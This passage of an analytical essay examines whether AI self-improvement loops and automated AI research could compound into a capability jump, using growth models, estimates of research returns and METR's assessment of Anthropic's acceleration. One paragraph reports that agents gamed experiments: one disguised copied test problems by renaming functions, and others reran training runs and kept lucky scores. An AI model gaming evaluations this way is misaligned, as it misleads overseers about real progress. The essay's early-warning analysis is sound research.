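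Their method also shows how such a loop can stall. A loop that learns only from successes gets most of its practice in areas where it already succeeds. The recorded agents rarely produced any measurable improvement on difficult mathematics, so the filter removed most of those sessions and the new model learned little about the subject. It scored zero on AIME in a shorter version of the benchmark.

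Inventing a new training method is harder than applying a known one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to devise a post-training technique. The researchers compared the results with a human-made technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no gain. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match the human technique, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye nonetheless call recent progress exceptionally fast and expect models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

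In both experiments, agents inflated their results. In PostTrainBench, automated reviewers flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminated training data in 12 of its 84 runs, and in one case it had renamed functions to disguise copied test problems. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the one that scored best by chance. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average, even if the method is useless. A self-improvement loop that accepted such results would show steady gains without improving. Any warning based on a loop's gains therefore needs tests that the agents cannot see or rerun.

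### Whether the gains compound

Suppose the first round of a loop gains g points and each later round gains q times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total is

total = g × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q).

The total cannot exceed g/(1 − q) if q is below 1, but it has no limit if q is above 1. The table shows what happens when the first round gains 10 points.

| Round | Gain, q = 0.6 | Total | Gain, q = 0.9 | Total | Gain, q = 1.1 | Total |
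|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 20 | 8.1 | 27 | 12.1 | 33 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 23 | 6.6 | 41 | 14.6 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 25 | 3.9 | 65 | 23.6 | 159 |
| Limit | | 25 | | 100 | | none |

The first round of self-improvement looks the same whether or not gains will compound, so an impressive first result doesn't show which will happen. Better evidence is the gain per round, and whether it shrinks when computing power and human help per round stay the same. If people add more of either each round, the gains may continue because of those additions rather than the loop.

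A loop with q = 0.6 fades quickly enough to recognise after two or three rounds, but telling q = 0.9 from q = 1.1 takes longer. Opus 4.6's PostTrainBench score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs, so the difference between two such scores has an error of about 2.5 points. If the first round gains 10 points, the second gains 9 or 11, which are too close to tell apart. By the fifth round, the gains are 6.6 and 14.6, which are clearly different, but the loop with q = 1.1 has already gained 61 points in total. Five rounds take about 15 months if each lasts three months, but less than a week if each lasts a day, which leaves hardly any lead time.

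The choice of scale matters here, as it does for trend breaks, because a rescaling that makes steady progress look like acceleration can also raise q from below 1 to above it. Scores of 50, 60 and 69 give a q of 0.9, but squaring the scores raises q to about 1.06. A q close to 1 is therefore weak evidence either way.

A loop can also cause a jump without compounding. Suppose q is 0.6 but each round takes half as long as the one before. All the rounds together then take twice as long as the first, and the loop gains nearly all of its 25 points in that time. Whether that counts as a jump depends on how much the old trend would have gained over the same period. Observers should therefore record how long each round takes as well as how much it gains.

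Hardly anyone publishes gains over successive rounds, but PostTrainBench offers a rough substitute. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, scores rose from 9.9% to 17.1%, 23.2%, 28.6% and 33.8%. The gains of 7.2, 6.1, 5.4 and 5.3 points are steady or slowly shrinking. The last two scores come from the revised benchmark, and later points are probably harder to gain, since the first 30% mostly involves teaching models to follow instructions. More importantly, this is not a closed loop, because the agents trained small models from other developers, and people at Anthropic did much of the work of improving each Claude model.

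### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Salvaggio credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", which people now use for very different things. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* distinguishes the automation of AI research, in which people delegate a growing share of the work to AI, from recursive self-improvement, in which the whole process runs without human intervention. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press story, some leading companies use the term whenever AI feeds back into improving models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous work.

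Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) argues that a crude form is already under way because agents now help at every stage of reinforcement learning, including building the practice tasks. Under the strict definition, it has not happened, and Scribner (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *What "RSI" means*. Neither definition is useful as an early warning, because the broad one was met long ago and the strict one might be met only after a jump had begun.

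In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. When the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, launched the project, it observed that nobody had agreed on which signals should trigger closer monitoring. It wants to find thresholds that people can act on and set out how developers and governments should respond when a system crosses one.

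Comparing what each loop changed with what it took from outside gives a rough way to draw such a line.

| Loop | What it changed | What came from outside | Did later rounds build on the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Network weights | Rules of Go, learning method | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Model weights | Problems and their answers | Yes, within one training run |
| Absolute Zero | Model weights | Python checker, types of problem | Yes, within one training run |
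| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own code | Fixed model, benchmark, selection procedure | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including training code | Problem and automatic test | Yes, after months, through newer Gemini models |
| RSI-Dojo | Weights of a model that trains others | Stronger models' work, practice tasks | No |

AlphaGo Zero needed no human help between rounds and built on its own gains, but it could improve only at Go, so autonomy alone isn't enough to set a loop apart from routine development. A loop moves beyond routine development when it improves the ability to do AI research, the improved system runs the next round, and people no longer choose which changes to keep. None of the six loops meets all three conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, but it improved at programming rather than AI research in general, and its underlying model stayed fixed.

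Each loop also kept something fixed that limited its gains, such as a set of problems or an underlying model. This supports Salvaggio's expectation that closed loops converge, but it also suggests that gains can resume when people replace the fixed part with something better. A series of loops that each level off could then produce a steady trend.

### How often a new loop has been a false alarm

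None of the first five loops in the table would have been a useful public warning of a jump in general capability. AlphaGo Zero would have been a false alarm, since its skill never spread beyond board games. Absolute Zero, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine all appeared in May 2025, and the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its existing pace afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used the kind of reinforcement learning that probably drove the acceleration of 2024, but DeepSeek published it too late to serve as a warning, four months after OpenAI released o1-mini.

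That makes four false alarms and one late warning. Five well-known cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and three of them came out in the same month, so they are not fully independent. Researchers also rarely publish loops that fail, so the share of false alarms is probably higher among all the loops people try. But companies may run more effective loops in secret, and outsiders would miss those.

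New self-improvement loops, like tenfold increases in compute, have become too common to be useful warning signs. Gao and colleagues cite at least eight that appeared between March and September 2026. For example, Dream-RSI practises on simulations built from its past discoveries, and Self-Harness looks for weaknesses in an agent's software and tests repairs.

Thickstun says earlier attempts to have models train new AI systems brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, replies that companies are now much closer to such leaps. Results from successive rounds could help settle this. Gao and colleagues plan to have their trained model train an improved successor, but they have not yet done so. If that successor trained another, and the gains held up for four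 or five rounds on hidden tests with the same computing power each time, that would be a much stronger warning than another new loop. Because the team's models are small and open, outsiders could repeat the experiment.

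## Would automated AI research keep accelerating by itself?

If AI systems did all the research at an AI company, the company would become a self-improvement loop. This loop could improve AI in general, so whether its gains would grow or shrink each round matters more than it does for loops that improve only one skill. Researchers study this question with a model that economists built to explain how research improves technology.

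### The growth model

Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ describes how progress responds to more researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

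Under full automation, AI systems supply all the labour. If A measures how efficiently they run, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β),

where c combines the constants. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

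Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the current estimate for training efficiency. The table compares their case with r = 1 and r = 0.8 (λ = 0.8, β = 1), with all times in months.

| Doubling | Length, r = 1.39 | Total | Length, r = 1 | Total | Length, r = 0.8 | Total |
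|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

If r is 1.39, nine doublings in software take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. If r is 0.8, the same nine doublings take over six years, and progress slows to less than a third of today's pace.

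Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing and software improved ten times as fast, AI would progress about five times as fast as it has recently.

An r below 1 does not rule out a jump either. The pace would fall as software improved, but it could start very high if automation enlarged the workforce all at once. Suppose the workforce grew tenfold overnight and r was 0.8. Research would at first go about six times as fast (10^0.8 = 6.3), and software would double more than five times in the first half-year instead of 1.3 times. A capability gain of that proportion would be a jump as defined earlier, even though the pace would return to its old level in a little over two years. Eth and Davidson accordingly treat the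 initial speed-up separately from whether progress would then keep accelerating.

### Diminishing returns and the estimates of r

AI researchers have already found some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The value of r shows whether a growing workforce can outrun this depletion. When software improves at a steady rate, the model implies that

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort.

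An r of 2 means that every doubling of research effort brings two doublings of software quality.

Chan and colleagues took their numbers from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used the number of published papers in three areas of AI as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with estimates of how fast software in each area had improved. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The last two include values below 1. Other researchers have estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess.

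Paper counts miss ideas that come from outside an area. The transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, which were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Reasoning models may have made that assumption false. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, which probably makes r look higher than it would be on a fixed stock of chips. Leaving out post-training and better agent software makes r look lower.

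The value of 1.40 for λ is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas economists normally expect duplicated effort to keep λ at or below 1. With the same r and λ = 1, progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. So r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ.

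Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers. In natural logarithms, staff grew by 0.85 a year, compute by 1.3 and training efficiency by about 1.1. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of research spending. Dividing 1.1 by the weighted average of the inputs gives an r of 0.96. This calculation also leaves out research done outside OpenAI, but it shows that choosing another reasonable measure of effort can easily move r across the critical value. The evidence on diminishing returns is compatible with automated research either continuing to accelerate by itself or fizzling out.

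### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test new training methods. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for the condition r > 1 to still apply. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if each improvement made the next one so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

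Their data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ as the slope in

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

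The slope, σ, was 2.58. A second estimate allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading training runs, so that each experiment needs more compute as models grow. In that estimate, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what an experiment requires. The data are also weak on research compute, which is a crucial input. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for it, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training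 runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the conclusions if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Better use of small experiments could ease the shortage. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carried over to the largest models, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size run. But this one-off gain would not permanently lift the limit unless AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs. More efficient training doesn't lift the limit either, because it improves the experiments and the leading runs in the same proportion.

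Limited compute can prevent runaway growth and still allow a jump in capability. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula with σ at 0.83 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 12 days.

Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, σ = 1, in which extra labour always helps but counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. With two-thirds of spending going to compute, they cut r to a third of its original value, which lowers even their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

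### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that, under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

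Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip yields on those tasks. Each has its own r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed of research, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

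The estimate of r is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both values exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the combinations, which suggests that resistant tasks are not the main obstacle.

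That conclusion depends on how Tadepalli estimated capability. No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 METR tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. This is a poor approximation, because GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length. If AI's progress on open-ended research lags behind its progress on the checkable work in METR's tasks, the share of work that needs people will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

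Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven automation could cause a false alarm. Suppose half the cost of training comes from processes that AI can improve and half from processes that it cannot. AI might make the first half almost free, which would double the efficiency of training, but progress would then stall. They call this a growth spurt, and while it lasted it would look like the start of an explosion. To distinguish the two, observers would need to know which parts of training were improving and how much room each had left. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

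### Training runs and other slow steps

Leading training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not necessarily shorten them. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. The growth model above treats progress as continuous, so with r above 1 each doubling takes less time than the last. In the case Chan and colleagues worked out, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Ord shows that this is impossible if the generation time has a minimum, however much each round adds, because only a finite number of rounds can fit into that period.

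Even a moderate minimum time for each round of improvement would greatly limit acceleration. Software now improves about 1.6-fold every three months. If every round took three months, progress could reach ten times today's pace only if each round improved the software about a hundredfold.

However, developers can make some improvements by repeatedly refining an existing model, without a new training run. Ord notes that each cycle of a feedback loop can take from seconds, for an agent that redesigns its own software, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. But he expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly, because each changes only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

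Ord thinks an explosion might have several phases. Growth would be steady at first, then accelerate as AI shortened the time needed to develop each generation, then become steady again at a much higher rate, and finally level off. A trend break during the acceleration would be real, but extrapolating from it would overestimate later progress. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not be enough to tell which kind of growth was under way, because the outcome depends on how much further generation times can fall. Even if growth settled at a new steady rate, the change would not be harmless, because at ten times today's pace AI would make a decade's progress every year.

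Chance adds further uncertainty. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models improvements as arriving at random, at a rate that rises with each one. In this model, even if a forecaster knows every parameter, watching the early improvements does not reduce their uncertainty about the remaining time in proportion to the typical gap between improvements.

### Acceleration before full automation

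Cunningham and colleagues study a condition that could hold while people still do part of the research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as faster and faster progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. It requires that

R × P × Q > 1,

where R is the return to research, P is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of capability, and Q is the number of points gained from a given proportional rise in training efficiency.

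They estimate R at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put Q at about 6.5. P must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive than the previous model did.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude, a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. They also think the gain per point has been increasing.

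The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast training efficiency and research effort grow. If training efficiency grows 6.3-fold a year, the estimate Chan and colleagues use, instead of threefold, R rises to about 1.7 and the threshold falls to about 9%, almost exactly the observed gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months.

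### Measurements that would reveal r early

| Measurement | What it would help determine | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, year by year | Growth in efficiency | Estimates from open models and from older training runs |
| Spending on researchers, experiments and AI research labour | Growth in research effort | Total headcounts and rough compute estimates, but nothing on AI labour |
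| Progress by teams with randomly assigned compute budgets | Whether labour can replace chips | No results from leading companies |
| Research output with an older and a newer model | Research effort gained per point of capability | Mostly self-reported productivity |
| Length of each pretraining and reinforcement learning cycle | How far generation times can fall | Rough estimates of training time |

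Tadepalli finds that knowing the growth in efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this growth differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli combines estimates of training efficiency with one based on running costs. Running costs are closer to what determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Using the running-cost estimate alone would raise the efficiency r from 1.07 to 1.36, but that estimate comes from a small set of open models.

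Companies hold most of the missing data. Anthropic, for example, has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the individual ratings. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

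Some of this information would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would help show whether compute is the bottleneck. A randomised trial comparing old and new models would be more reliable, but companies would have to keep some researchers from using the best model.

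Waiting to measure r from observed progress would leave little lead time. If r were 1.39, three successive doublings of software quality would take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. An observer would have to separate this speedup from the effect of any chips and staff added in the meantime. Software progress would reach ten times today's pace less than seven months after the third doubling.

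## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence on this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR could not publish most of the evidence for this.

Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 times to 12 times, partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much sooner someone finishes a task, some how much more a researcher gets done overall, and some how much faster a company's models improve. The speed-up usually shrinks from each of these measures to the next, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and researchers are only one input to progress. For example, a programmer could write code ten times faster with AI while the company's models improve only 1.5 times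 as fast as before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models. But METR did learn when each model became available to most employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

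The main public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is a break in the trend but not a jump.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The break date matters too. After Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic calculated that its pace had risen 1.9-fold if the break came with Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it came with Opus 4.6, one model later. With so few models after the later date, a single strong one could determine the slope.

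When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and unpublished data. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR was unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

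METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. If so, without AI, Anthropic's pace would have been about 1.2 times its earlier level, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

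Most of the speed-up seems to come from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the debate over whether scarce chips and slow experiments will limit acceleration, but outsiders cannot see the details.

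### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it made the redactions to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say where its conclusions depended on redacted material. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful, because uncertainty about efficiency growth is the largest obstacle to calculating r.

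Readers therefore cannot check the 80% figure, and it is best treated as an informed guess. Even full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

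METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future. These disclosures help readers judge METR's independence, but don't replace the missing data.

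Even a small gap between public and private statements can matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

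### Other explanations for the doubling

One rival explanation is that gains from reinforcement learning arrived late. In support of it, nostalgebraist also argues that if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did originally. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024.

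This explanation fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why Anthropic's pace was still high a year later. A lasting faster pace does not by itself suggest AI assistance, since OpenAI also kept its faster pace long after 2024. A further acceleration at Anthropic, or a second one at OpenAI, would be better evidence, though METR would still have to rule out another change in training methods.

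OpenAI's data offer a partial test of METR's conclusion, because its researchers have similar agents. If agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a comparable effect at OpenAI. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's November data count against the conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown about tenfold since July, and code output per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

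The flat number of experiments is weaker evidence against a speedup than it seems. If chips limit how many experiments researchers can run, AI can still help them learn more from each one by improving its design and catching faults before it starts. But the data do show that researchers can use more tokens and produce more code without running more experiments, so neither tokens nor code is a good measure of research speed.

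Another possibility is that one unusually large model distorted the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted Anthropic's scores with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the old one. The ratio was 1.69 when the fit allowed ten weeks for the new model's help to affect later models. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

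A one-time jump alone does not fit the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos, with no later change in pace, could explain the released models. But unreleased models kept scoring well above the old trend, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. A jump combined with a milder acceleration remains possible. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and that another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had redacted.

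These rival explanations reduce AI's share of the acceleration without eliminating it. They also affect how much faster researchers would have to work to produce the acceleration.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers' work roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

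1. Capability depends on effective compute. If training compute keeps its old growth rate, more efficient software has to supply all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share are uncertain.
2. Research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute does not speed up, research speed grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
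3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace then takes still more labour, so Cotra guesses that the required speed-up has reached about 10.

Cotra compares a tenfold productivity gain to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving Anthropic ten times as many employees, because a larger team duplicates work and has to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration. At a factor of four, a company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and staff who did four hours of work in every hour.

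The published growth rates make it possible to check the first step. If overall progress is p times as fast, software must improve m times as fast, where

m = p + (p − 1) × (growth of training compute / growth of software efficiency).

Training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 6.3-fold, so the ratio of compute's logarithmic growth rate to efficiency's is 0.87. Doubling overall progress then requires m = 2.9, which is within Cotra's range. The next table gives the labour speed-up needed at the start, before ideas become harder to find, if AI causes all of the acceleration.

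| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour's weight 0.55 | Labour's weight 0.5 | Labour's weight one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 1.63 times | 2.2 times | 4.1 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 2 times | 2.9 times | 6.8 | 8.3 | 24 |

The weight is the exponent on labour in the formula for research speed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested 0.55, and Cotra uses 0.5. A weight of one-third corresponds to Ho and Whitfill's assumption that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending. The required speed-up falls from 8.3 to 3.1 if Anthropic's acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, and nearly triples if experiments depend more on chips than Cotra assumes.

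Cotra's third step is even more sensitive. Suppose AI makes software improve 2.5 times as fast, labour and compute count equally, and λ and β in the growth model are 1.40 and 1.01, the values Chan and colleagues use. Labour would need to be 3.7 times as fast at first, 10 times after three months and 27 times after six, when software would be two doublings ahead of where the old pace would have taken it. A tenfold speed-up therefore fits an acceleration that AI has driven for about three months, but not one it has driven for a year. METR believes other factors mattered in late 2025, which makes a tenfold speed-up easier to reconcile with the data.

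Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji reactions. Reasonable changes in the assumptions can also shift the inferred figure severalfold, so its agreement with the polls adds little support.

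The inference is still useful because it shows that overall progress can be a misleading early sign. Labour might already be several times faster by the time a company notices that its models are improving twice as fast. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r and the bottlenecks, which a company can't work out from the doubling alone.

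### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, also used code output to estimate the same labour speed-up, meaning how much more research each person got done. The estimate uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR colleagues disagree with some of Kwa's assumptions.

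In the simplest version, researchers originally spent half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. Then

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This equation treats code and other work as partial substitutes. Kwa found that the result barely changes under other assumptions, because each must account for the same eightfold increase in code. If code easily replaced other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a 4.2-fold hourly speed-up would be enough to produce the extra code. If code were of little use without other work, they would spend less time coding, which would free a lot of time for other work but require a much greater hourly speed-up, perhaps 23-fold. Across these cases, overall research output rises 2.75 to 3.07 times.

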